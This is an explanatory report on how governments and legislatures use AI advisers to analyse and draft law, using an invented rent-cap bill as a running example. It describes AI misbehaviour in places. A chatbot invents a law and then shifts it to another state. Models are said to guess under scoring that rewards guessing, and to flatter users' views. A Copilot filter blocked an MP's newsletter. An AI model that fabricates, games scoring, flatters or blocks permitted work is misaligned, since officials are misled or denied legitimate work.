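# AI advisers in policymaking and legislative analysis

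## What does an AI adviser on policy do?

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a policy or legislative decision that a person or official body formally makes. Governments, parliaments and city councils use these systems to summarise bills, compare amendments, look for precedents, draft text and recommend policies. Most recent ones use language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request.

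Staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks filter and frame the information that reaches a member of parliament. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tests six models on Romanian legislative proposals, treats the language model as a new kind of adviser alongside them. The paper uses an idea from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent and cannot fully see how the agent does it. Here the politician is the principal and the model is the agent. The model may carry biases from its training, and these may be harder to identify than a lobbyist's, since one can ask who pays the lobbyist. The politician also has to choose among competing models without knowing which is best.

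*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) treats policymaking as information processing, since policymakers have far more information than they can attend to. It divides the work into four tasks: collecting information, interpreting it, combining it (or "synthesis") and drafting. To illustrate these tasks, suppose a city council is considering a bill that would cap rent increases at 3 per cent a year for five years on flats built before 2020. The council's housing committee wants advice before the vote.

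### One bill, four tasks

A human analyst on the committee's staff would start by collecting the city's rent statistics, the national law that limits what a council may regulate, and as much research as a fortnight allows. The analyst would also call colleagues in cities that have tried a cap, who might mention something nobody has published, such as landlords getting round the cap by charging separately for furniture. An AI adviser has no such colleagues, but it can search more text than a team could read, including parliamentary debates, existing policies, citizens' views and the press. Language models can also extract themes from interviews and online forums, according to *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), though people who post online are not a representative sample. A thousand forum posts by angry tenants would reveal little about people who have yet to move to the city.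 An AI adviser may also favour evidence that it meets early or repeatedly, as AI research systems did in a benchmark cited in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026). If forty local newspapers reprinted one press release from a landlords' association, the adviser might give it more weight than it deserves.

Interpreting means working out what the material shows. Many studies have examined rent control. *Rent Control* (Kholodilin, 2024), a report for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, counts studies by the direction of the effect they found. Six of the eight effects it covers are the most relevant to the invented bill.

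| What the studies measured | Studies | Found a fall | Found no effect | Found a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled housing | 65 | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents in uncontrolled housing | 17 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Construction | 16 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Residents' mobility | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Home ownership | 22 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

An AI adviser can set studies side by side in this way and give the analyst a comparison to check. A count of studies leaves out the size of each effect, so a study that found a tiny fall in construction counts as much as one that found a collapse. The invented bill exempts flats built since 2020, and findings from cities without such an exemption may not carry over. The report's summary refers to 196 studies and its main text to 206 works. The eight counts add up to exactly 196, so that number seems to be a total of findings, in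 which a study of both rents and construction would be counted twice. An analyst might also wonder about the publisher's politics, but Kholodilin (2024) reached much the same view in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, a journal article on the same literature. A capable model may catch all of this, but it is more likely to if the user asks for these checks in the prompt, which is the request and background text given to the model.

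Combining turns the separate findings into one view for the committee. The human analyst's knowledge helps here, for instance that the committee rejected a rent subsidy last year and will not consider another. Fourie and colleagues see the AI adviser's role as producing a first combined view for experts to question. They also suggest the reverse, in which the analyst writes the assessment and uses the model to check it for bias.

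The commercial tools for this job are called "deep research" systems. They search the web and read pages repeatedly until they have gathered a pool of evidence, then write a structured report. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main difficulty is reconciling sources and organising a consistent account, more than finding individual facts. Many of these systems use several agents, AI programs that each do part of the task and pass on the result. Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone, in which both content and citations can get corrupted along the way. They traced the errors in the final reports of one system, AI-Q, and found that 84.7 per cent arose in the agent that coordinates the others. About 31 per cent of that agent's errors were invented content, and the rest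 were citation mistakes.

The next task is drafting. A human drafter will ask whether a flat converted from offices in 2021 counts as built before 2020, and whether the 3 per cent covers service charges, because a court may have to decide. Fourie and colleagues consider drafting perhaps the strongest use of current models, which can produce a fluent first draft, restructure unclear text and rewrite the same content for different audiences. But Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relays a Politico story in which someone who had advised the US House of Representatives' drafting lawyers said the lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch. That is one person's judgement, and nobody has published a measurement. The two views are compatible, because a memo to the committee needs to be clear, whereas a statute also has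 to hold up when a landlord's lawyer challenges its wording.

The strongest models cannot yet do all of this work unaided. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Advice, decision and deliberation

The four tasks give the committee a memo and a draft bill. The council then decides by formal vote whether to change the law, and its members answer to the voters for that decision. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to be answerable for each decision to which a model contributed, without being able to pass that responsibility to the model. Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, likewise argues that AI changes how governments produce and use knowledge but does not transfer policy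 to machines. Designers of advisory tools make the same distinction. In *OmouAI*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) describe their system, in which a user argues a policy through with simulated stakeholders and experts, as support for argument, not as a system that makes decisions.

In practice, advice can determine much of what policymakers decide. If an adviser's memo describes three versions of a rent cap and leaves out a fourth, the council will probably never vote on the fourth.

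Deliberation, the weighing of reasons with others before a decision, also differs from voting, which only counts preferences. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, describes the ideal form among citizens as an inclusive and reasoned exchange of arguments aimed at mutual understanding. Suppose the council has fifteen members and the cap would pass by eight votes to seven. Discussion might reveal that three of the seven opponents worry only about people who let out a single flat, and would support the bill if it exempted them. A vote on the original text would record seven noes but not the reasons for them. An AI adviser can help with counting by sorting 4,000 consultation replies into "for" and "against", and with deliberation by setting out the reasons in those replies, including a good one that only two people gave.

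### Three kinds of claim

The arguments in such a debate differ in what it would take to settle them. Vasileiou and colleagues label every argument in their system as empirical, predictive or normative. An empirical claim is about how things are now, such as "a third of the city's tenants spend more than 40 per cent of their income on rent", and a household survey can settle it. A predictive claim is about what a policy would cause, such as "the cap will reduce the number of new flats". Using evidence from elsewhere to judge it means assuming that this city and this cap resemble the ones studied. A normative claim is about what ought to be done or what matters more, such as "the council should protect the tenants it has before it makes room for newcomers", and a survey can't settle it.

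For this reason, OmouAI handles the claims differently. Each simulated participant has a short list of value commitments and a description of the kinds of evidence it accepts. The system scores an empirical or predictive argument by the evidence the participant finds for it, and a normative argument by how well it fits the participant's values. A simulated tenant and a simulated landlord can therefore give the same normative argument very different scores even if neither has a fact wrong.

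Ordinary political statements tend to mix factual claims with value judgements. "The rent cap would damage the city" contains a forecast and a judgement about which changes count as damage. Kholodilin notes that some effects of rent control, such as higher home ownership, may look good to some people and bad to others, and calls this a matter of political value judgement. But Kholodilin also maintains that a rent control is sensible only when its net benefit is positive. This is also a value judgement, because a council member could hold that secure homes for existing tenants are worth some overall loss. Researchers disagree about how cleanly an adviser can separate facts from values.

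### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. As Fourie and colleagues describe it, the system splits the input into tokens and converts each into a list of numbers that places related concepts near one another. It processes all the tokens together to take context into account, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "the rent cap would reduce the supply of", the word "housing" would get a high probability and "bread" a very low one. Because the choice involves chance, the same prompt can produce different answers.

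The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict missing or next words in an enormous body of text, then train it on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. The model will tend to give poor coverage of subjects that are rare in the training text, such as the housing law of a small country.

Predicting likely text does not involve checking whether it is true, so a language model can present invented facts, quotations or sources as real. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it partly to the way developers test models. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average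 by guessing and zero by admitting uncertainty, so optimising for the test favours guessing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of existing tests. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input, but also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

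The usual remedy is document retrieval, which means fetching relevant passages from a chosen collection and giving them to the model before it answers. For the rent cap, the collection might hold the city's ordinances, the committee's past papers and the housing studies. When the chair asks whether a cap needs national approval, a search component finds the relevant sections and the model uses them to write an answer, often with citations. Retrieval lowers the rate of invented content but does not eliminate it, according to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The search may also return an irrelevant or outdated document, which the model may use as though it supported the answer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that this mistake can be harder to detect because the cited source exists. *SoK* (2026) explains that problems also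 arise when the passages are on the right topic but do not contain the answer, or when they contradict one another.

Citations therefore need checking, even from systems that search the web. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined ten systems from 2024 and 2025 and found that between 3 and 13 per cent of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. With a tool for testing links, three models reduced the share of non-working addresses to below 1 per cent. But even when a link works, the cited document may not have influenced the statement beside it, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out.

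In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy after an internal inquiry confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want, so a chair who asks why the rent cap will work gets a more favourable memo than one who asks whether it will work. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They may adopt a wrong finding or fail to look for a problem the machine missed.

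### Before language models

Governments used computers for policy advice long before 2022. Simulation models apply the rules of a proposed tax or benefit to household data to calculate who would gain or lose. Expert systems encode specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, and Hurley and Wallace assessed them as decision aids for public managers in a 1986 article that Filgueiras cites. Parliaments and researchers used text classification to sort bills and speeches by subject, and Madrid used similar methods to group proposals that residents submitted to its online platform. Each of these tools did a narrow job, usually with a specialist to run it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an official with a web browser could ask for a summary of a bill, ask questions about it and request a new draft in ordinary language and in one sitting. Newer systems can also plan and carry out several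 steps by themselves, such as finding and reading sources for a deep research report. The older tools had one advantage for an adviser who must defend a number in committee, because an analyst could usually open the simulation or the rule book and find the assumption that produced it.

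## How do legislatures use AI to analyse and draft law?

Most of the AI tools that parliaments run themselves still do one narrow job, such as labelling bills by subject or sorting amendments, and staff check the output. Members and their assistants also use general chatbots on their own initiative, often without telling anyone. The official tools are easier to count because parliaments answer surveys about them.

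### How many legislatures use AI

*From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary data from a 2026 survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, in which 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI. The figure does not distinguish between uses, so a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe debates presumably counts the same as one that drafts laws with a language model.

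Thirty-six parliaments and single chambers answered a survey by COSAC (2026), the conference of EU-affairs committees from the EU's parliaments. Seventeen used commercial or other outside tools and 12 had built their own. The Finnish and European Parliaments reported both, so three-quarters of respondents (27) had some AI tool. Four more were considering one and five had no plans.

Of the 30 respondents that described what the tools were for, 18 named drafting or summarising documents, 16 research and 14 translation, but only five named the analysis of legislative proposals. Twenty-four of 33 said AI saved time in drafting or research. These are the administrations' own impressions, and the Danish parliament said its tools were too new for it to know the benefits yet. Twenty-six of the 33 listed accuracy or reliability among their main worries.

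In the United States, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) surveys state legislative staff. In 2024 it heard from staff in at least eight states who were using AI tools, including ChatGPT to summarise bill reports. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter on state legislatures, reports that the share of legislative staff using AI rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025. The share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20 to 23.5 per cent. Will Clark of the NCSL thinks actual use is higher, because the survey counts only people willing to admit it.

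### A bill's path through the tools

Suppose the rent-cap bill is now before a national parliament that has every AI tool other parliaments have designed. The IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) catalogues such designs from eight countries and the European Parliament. Each entry describes how a tool should work, which doesn't prove that the tool is running, but the COSAC survey confirms that several are.

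Officials first record what the bill is about, so that people can find it later. In the Italian Chamber of Deputies' design, a model suggests labels from EuroVoc, the EU's multilingual list of subjects, and the user accepts or changes them before the system stores them. For the rent cap, the labels might be "rent" and "housing policy". The Chamber proposes to judge the tool partly by the share of documents whose labels nobody changed. That measure could overstate the tool's accuracy if officials accept suggestions out of habit.

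The European Parliament uses a larger version, which was trained on more than 3.2 million documents, works in 24 languages and gives each suggested label a confidence score. The Parliament set a threshold of 0.46 for the tool's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the labels it attaches that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). If precision and recall were both 0.46, the F1 score would also be 0.46, more than half of the tool's labels would be wrong, and it would miss more than half of the right ones. With over 7,000 labels to choose from, many of the wrong ones may be close to the right ones, but someone still has to correct them.

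Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has an AI system designed to label new bills automatically from a short list of broad themes, such as health or economics. Staff correct mistakes afterwards, and the Chamber plans to retrain the model on their corrections. An error does little harm because it only puts a bill on the wrong page of a website until someone notices.

The next job is to find the existing law that the bill affects. When a Brazilian deputy requests a new bill, one AI tool sends the request to the right group of lawmaking experts in the Chamber. Another picks out the most relevant documents for the expert handling the request, who decides which of them matter. These tasks are typical of Ulysses, the suite of AI tools that the Chamber has developed. De Vrieze, in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, considers Ulysses perhaps the most comprehensive parliamentary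 system, with functions from bill analysis to contact with citizens. The Chamber has also designed a tool that sorts citizens' comments on a bill into the main arguments for and against. Brazil's Senate has its own retrieval system, APPoIAr, which helps staff with questions about federal law and the Senate's internal rules.

The UK House of Commons uses a related kind of search on the written questions that members put to ministers. House rules bar members from repeating a question that a minister has already answered, so staff need to spot duplicates. Their tool lists earlier questions at least 80 per cent similar to the new one, and staff then decide whether the rules apply, according to an answer in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). A similarity of 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the question is a duplicate. "Will the minister cap rent increases at 3 per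 cent?" and "Will the minister cap rent increases at 8 per cent?" share almost every word, but a minister could answer yes to one and no to the other. The member who prompted the answer had asked how accurate the tool was. The answer described it as helpful for finding identical or nearly identical text but gave no error rate.

The search tool began as part of a more ambitious project. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, says that the office handling written questions had been receiving sometimes 500 or more a day, against a historical average of about 300. Developers spent several months on the problem, hoping at first to build a tool that would edit the questions automatically. They made less progress on the editing tool than on the search, and the office chose to apply fewer editing rules instead. The search tool is still in use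 and saves some staff time, although accounts differ on how much. Davies, a senior official of the House, has noticed that the groups involved in an AI project often describe its results quite differently afterwards. She now wants developers, users and managers to agree, before a project starts, on what problem they are solving and whether it needs AI.

The volume of text grows quickly once members start proposing amendments. The Italian Chamber has designed one tool that scores how similar amendments are and another that rearranges them from order of arrival into voting order. Brazil's Chamber groups amendments by meaning. Both French chambers told COSAC that they use AI to sort and classify amendments, and the Italian Senate uses a program called GEM to manage, edit and partly process them.

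Suppose one amendment to a rent cap changes "3 per cent" to "5 per cent", while another replaces the whole clause with a new one that sets a 5 per cent limit. A word-by-word comparison would show two very different amendments. Comparing their meaning would group them together, which is what a committee wants, but might well add a third amendment that lowers the cap to 1 per cent, because it covers the same subject. Staff therefore have to read each group before anyone treats the amendments in it as equivalent.

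Another design from the Italian Senate shows how a law would read if amended, side by side with the current text. The US House of Representatives has offered its staff a comparable tool, the Comparative Print Suite, since 2022. It can show how a bill would change existing law or how two versions of a bill differ. These comparisons are easier to check than a similarity score because the reader can see every changed word.

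Checking for legal conflicts is harder, and the tools mostly handle the mechanical parts. The Italian Senate's Linkoln program recognises references to other laws. If the rent-cap bill cites section 12 of a housing act, software can mark the reference and an official can look up the section. The Senate has also designed a check on whether a text follows the official drafting rules. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has designed assistants that assess whether a bill is admissible and what kind of quorum it needs. De Vrieze mentions an Italian pilot that went further by checking amendments against constitutional and legal constraints.

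Lawyers still answer questions of interpretation, such as whether section 12 permits a cap on flats that a charity lets to students. In South Dakota, every bill goes through the legal experts of the Legislative Research Council. Hult (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* that the council's head, John McCullough, doubts that any AI tool can reliably find conflicts with existing law. McCullough had asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative matter, and it cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he pointed this out, the chatbot apologised and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. The council's lawyers do use legal research services with built-in AI to find material faster.

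Legislatures most often use AI to produce summaries. The Italian Chamber's catalogue lists a language model that summarises notes for the dossiers on bills, and a tool that divides the record of a sitting by subject and summarises each part for staff to work from. The UK House of Lords has built a trial system that summarises written evidence sent to committees. Iowa's House of Representatives introduced a commercial platform called Legible in its 2025 session. Staff from both parties used it to analyse bills and track more than 2,000 of them, and they can also ask it questions about a document. Spain's parliament told COSAC that people must supervise AI summaries to correct invented content.

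Guidance issued in April 2026 by Idaho's Legislative Services Office, which McNally describes, shows staff how to supervise AI through a real task, summarising the money going to a state treatment centre. The first prompt sets out the role, the audience and the style. Later prompts ask ChatGPT to find the relevant part of the spending bill, identify differences between the bill and the official budget book, and write a one-page summary. Staff then close ChatGPT and check every figure and statement by hand. The budget book gives them a source to check against other than the model's own answer.

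Estimating a bill's effects seems to be the least developed step. De Vrieze reports that the French National Assembly has created tools that use open data to model a bill's fiscal and social effects. Chile has a "regulatory impact assistant", but its stated purpose is to improve a bill's legal correctness and feasibility. The IPU's *The role of AI in parliaments* lists impact analysis as a possible use, and notes that many of the uses it describes are still untried or in pilots.

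Estimating how many fewer flats builders would start under a rent cap requires housing data and an assumption about how builders would react. A language model can help find the data and explain the result, but a figure it produces without a calculation is a guess.

### Official chatbots

Some legislatures now offer staff and members a general chatbot as well as specialised tools. The European Parliament is building one called the EPGenAI Hub. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, Mistral Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among its models. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament was testing the Hub in July 2026 and hoped to start introducing it as early as September. About 2,100 staff, roughly a fifth of the total, were already using some form of AI every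 day.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that the Parliament was still building the Hub in November. The Hub runs on the Parliament's own systems and is for sensitive work, so that nobody needs to paste a confidential draft into a public website. Commercial chatbots will remain available for less sensitive tasks. This may solve the confidentiality problem, but hosting a model internally does not make its legal references more accurate.

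Mauritius's National Assembly first agreed rules for AI and then built a portal that works from the assembly's own structured records. Rey illustrates the advantage with the example of asking what stage a bill has reached. A system connected to the chamber's records can look up which committee has the bill and what has happened to it, while a public chatbot may only be able to guess from the general meaning of "in committee".

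The UK Parliament tested the full version of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's documents. It paused the wider rollout after finding that old sharing links might let Copilot show people material they should not see, including papers covered by parliamentary privilege. Davies also describes a filter in Copilot that blocks text resembling political advocacy. The filter makes sense for most offices, but it stopped a member of parliament from writing a newsletter.

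The specialists who help individual MPs draft bills and amendments have Copilot Chat, a simpler version of Copilot. According to an official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026), nobody records whether or when they use it, so the Commons cannot tell how many of those bills a language model helped to write. McNally has heard that the Massachusetts legislature quietly gave its staff Copilot in the summer of 2025.

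### Unsanctioned use

Members and staff also use AI tools that their parliament has neither supplied nor approved. Rey cites a report from an IPU meeting of officials from 23 parliaments, which describes this "shadow AI" as a sign that official tools do not meet people's needs. Members may also lack training. Eighteen of COSAC's 36 respondents had trained only staff to use AI or understand its implications, and seven had also trained members.

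In July 2026 several European Parliament committee chairs complained that members and assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. They had noticed more amendments arriving for translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that do not exist. Each of the first two signs is weak evidence on its own, since a controversial bill can also attract many amendments and assistants copy one another's wording. A reference to a non-existent law is stronger evidence, though people can also mistype a law's number.

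In one case an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. The member probably got the advice in a few minutes. A parliament can lose time overall even when every member who uses a chatbot saves some, because someone else has to check the output. The same problem underlies the complaint that US House lawyers spend longer correcting AI-drafted bills than writing their own.

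The South Dakota legislators Hult interviewed were fairly open about using AI. Senator Amber Hulse, a lawyer, had two days to find out which other states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague amend his bill. Representative Kent Roe refines all his draft bills with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He recommends asking a question ten times and trusting the answer if about nine replies are similar. This can expose answers that vary by chance. But a model that has learned a mistake from its training text may repeat it in all ten replies, so Roe is right to cross-check the answers as well.

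Hult reports no rule that either legislator broke. The Legislative Research Council has no formal policy on generative AI, and most of the people interviewed trusted the council's review and the repeated votes on each bill to catch errors. Senator Liz Larson was less comfortable. She felt that research standards had fallen within a year and that colleagues were no longer embarrassed to admit they had just looked something up.

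### Bills written by AI

The best-known AI-written law dates from 2023, when such drafting was still new. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He did not tell his colleagues, who passed it unanimously, according to Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*. Rosário revealed the experiment a week after the draft became law, about six months after he had submitted it. The episode showed that a council could pass a short, uncontroversial text without anyone noticing its origin, but it is poor evidence about longer or more disputed bills.

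By 2026 some legislators were mentioning such help in public. Representative John Hughes told a South Dakota committee in February that he had used Grok, with Roe's help, to fit his property tax bill into the state's existing tax system, and was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill that morning. Representative Scott Odenbach has asked Grok for first drafts of bills but could not recall which ones, which leaves later researchers little chance of identifying them.

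### AI-written speeches and what detectors can show

In September 2026 The Economist reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged as much as 20 per cent of what members say in Canada's House of Commons as AI-generated. Members disagreed about the practice in The Canadian Press' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Some flatly denied using AI to write their remarks. Conservative MP Sandra Cobena thought everyone was using it and should do so carefully.

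Canada is not unusual. The Economist's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian edition of its article, gives a figure for British debates. Allen's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (2026) tested speeches in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Chalmers University of Technology (*MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*) and Edinburgh Napier University (*Calls for greater transparency*) studied written motions.

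| Legislature | Text examined | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, House of Commons | Speech on the floor | Up to 20% | The Canadian Press |
| UK Parliament | Words spoken in debates | About 10% | The Economist |
| Wales, Senedd | 300 extracts from after ChatGPT's release | 14% | Allen |
| Sweden, Riksdag | About 3,000 motions | Almost 10% | Chalmers University of Technology |
| UK Parliament | About 4,200 motions | About 6% | Edinburgh Napier University |

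The percentages are not directly comparable, because some count words and others count whole documents that contain any AI-assisted passage. This kind of detector is an AI system that learns from examples of human and AI writing, then estimates which a new text more closely resembles. It relies only on the text and has no direct evidence that the member used a chatbot.

Allen's test is informative because it has a control. He took 300 extracts from before ChatGPT's release and matched each with a later one of similar length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the early extracts and 43 of the later ones. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human speeches, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the early extracts, so its true error rate on such material is probably below 1 per cent. Even at that rate, errors would explain only about three of the 43. The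 share of speeches flagged also rose over time, from 1 per cent in 2024–25 to 15 per cent in early 2026 and 27 per cent after that year's election. New members with a different style, or people picking up phrases common in chatbot output, might explain part of the rise, but are very unlikely to explain most of it.

In the study of British motions, the share with AI-assisted content also rose from year to year. A steady rate of mistaken flags would inflate every year's figure but would not make the share grow, so the increase is better evidence of AI use than the level in any one year. The researchers were surprised that none of the flagged motions, British or Swedish, disclosed AI use.

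A detector that is accurate enough to measure a trend may still be too inaccurate to justify accusing a particular member. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 speeches, and that a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 900. It flags 99 speeches, close to the true 100, but nine of those were written without AI, and it misses ten that AI wrote. Occasionally there is better evidence against an individual. In June 2026 Bill Oliver, a member of New Brunswick's legislature in Canada, appeared to read out chatbot wording left in a printed speech, according to *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern*, an analysis by a company that sells a detector.

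The analysis *how does congressmember use ai* avoids AI detectors because of their false positives and instead tracks words that AI overuses in ten years of speeches in the US Congress. It notes that this method can show a rise in those words but cannot prove a rise in the use of AI.

Detectors also measure wording, which is a poor guide to where a member got advice. They may flag a speech by a member who wrote an argument against a rent cap and asked a chatbot to polish it. But they would probably miss one by a member who relied on AI far more, asking the chatbot which way to vote and then putting its three best arguments in their own words.

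## What happened when ministries and cabinets took up AI advisers?

Governments have given AI advisers to thousands of civil servants and, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to the cabinet itself. The most detailed official evaluation comes from a British ministry and relies mostly on staff's own estimates of the time they saved. The UAE's best-known figure, that AI will make law-making up to 70 per cent faster, is a forecast for a system that was still under development in November 2026.

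### The UAE's legislative system

In April 2025 the UAE cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that would help plan, draft and revise laws. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. It would track the effects of laws daily, follow legislation abroad and regularly suggest changes. If a new federal rule let pharmacies deliver medicines by drone while an older local rule required a pharmacist to hand them over in person, a system that held both texts could flag the conflict while officials were still drafting.

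The cabinet's General Secretariat explained its reasons to more than 120 officials the next month. According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the number of regulations had grown and some repeated or overlapped others, which made them hard to monitor and update. The secretariat also wanted to simulate a regulation's effects before issuing it and measure them afterwards. Human legislators would still approve and issue the text.

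A government white paper followed in January 2026, written by the secretariat with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. In UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), a PwC partner describes the firm as the project's "strategic partner", so at least one of the white paper's contributors has a commercial interest in the system. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* reports that one of the white paper's principles puts coherent and clear legislation ahead of faster law. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the plan succeeds. This would burden them even if each change were an improvement.

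### The claim of 70 per cent faster law-making

The 70 percent figure comes from the April 2025 announcement, which said that the system "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent". The cabinet was only approving the project that day, so nobody could have measured its effect. In January 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was still developing the system, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that she said much the same on 20 November, when the target was still up to 70 percent and the government hoped to make the system available to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027.

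Some coverage has presented the forecast as an achieved result. Middle East AI News, a newsletter that discloses AI assistance in its writing and editing, reported in September 2026 that trials in early 2025 had "successfully accelerated legislative processes by up to 70 percent". The same article also describes the project as "designed to" achieve that speed, which matches the official account. An AI adviser asked whether AI speeds up law-making could easily find the claim about the trials and cite it with a working link.

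Even as a forecast, the figure is hard to interpret. If a law now takes ten months, cutting the time by 70 per cent would leave three months, but working 70 per cent faster would leave almost six (10 ÷ 1.7). The secretariat also forecast a cut "from months to weeks", which suggests that it means the larger saving. But "up to" sets only a maximum, so a saving of 5 per cent would also fit.

The time saved also depends on how long each stage takes. The announcement covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. If drafting takes two of the ten months, a model that drafted instantly would save only 20 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would require large savings in the other stages too, including those where people have to read and agree to the text.

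### AI in the UAE cabinet

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* mentions an earlier successful trial in cabinet meetings but gives no data from it.

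On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved the launch of another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which has 32 specialised AI assistants. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that the system also works with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The official announcement does not mention the National AI System, so it is unclear whether the new system replaced it. The announcement also gives no results from the eight months since January.

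The UAE government has not published how its 32 AI assistants divide the work. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert interviewed in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), suggests that different assistants could examine a policy's effects on the budget, families and the environment at the same time. In an ordinary ministry, the file might pass from one team to the next. Abdelnour thinks simultaneous analysis would leave officials more time to discuss the options, but he expects them to check the inputs and weigh the political and ethical questions themselves.

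Suppose the cabinet is considering a cut in fuel subsidies. One assistant might forecast a saving for the budget, another higher costs for poor families, and a third lower emissions. A minister could ask for the evidence behind each of these predictions. But if the system recommends the cut, that recommendation also depends on a judgement about how much each effect matters. Ministers would need to see the separate findings as well as the recommendation to notice that judgement.

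The assistants draw only on approved inputs and sources. This should reduce the risk that an unreliable website influences a cabinet paper, but it gives considerable influence to whoever approves them. If the approved sources included a ministry's own forecasts but none from its critics, all 32 assistants could repeat the ministry's mistakes, and ministers might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

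At the same meeting, the cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, which it expects to keep government business moving and speed up decision-making. Al Hammadi had said in January that responsibility and authority must remain "firmly human", and a federal decree-law now requires humans to review AI-generated decisions and recommendations, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). The effectiveness of that review will depend partly on how much time ministers have to read what the assistants produce.

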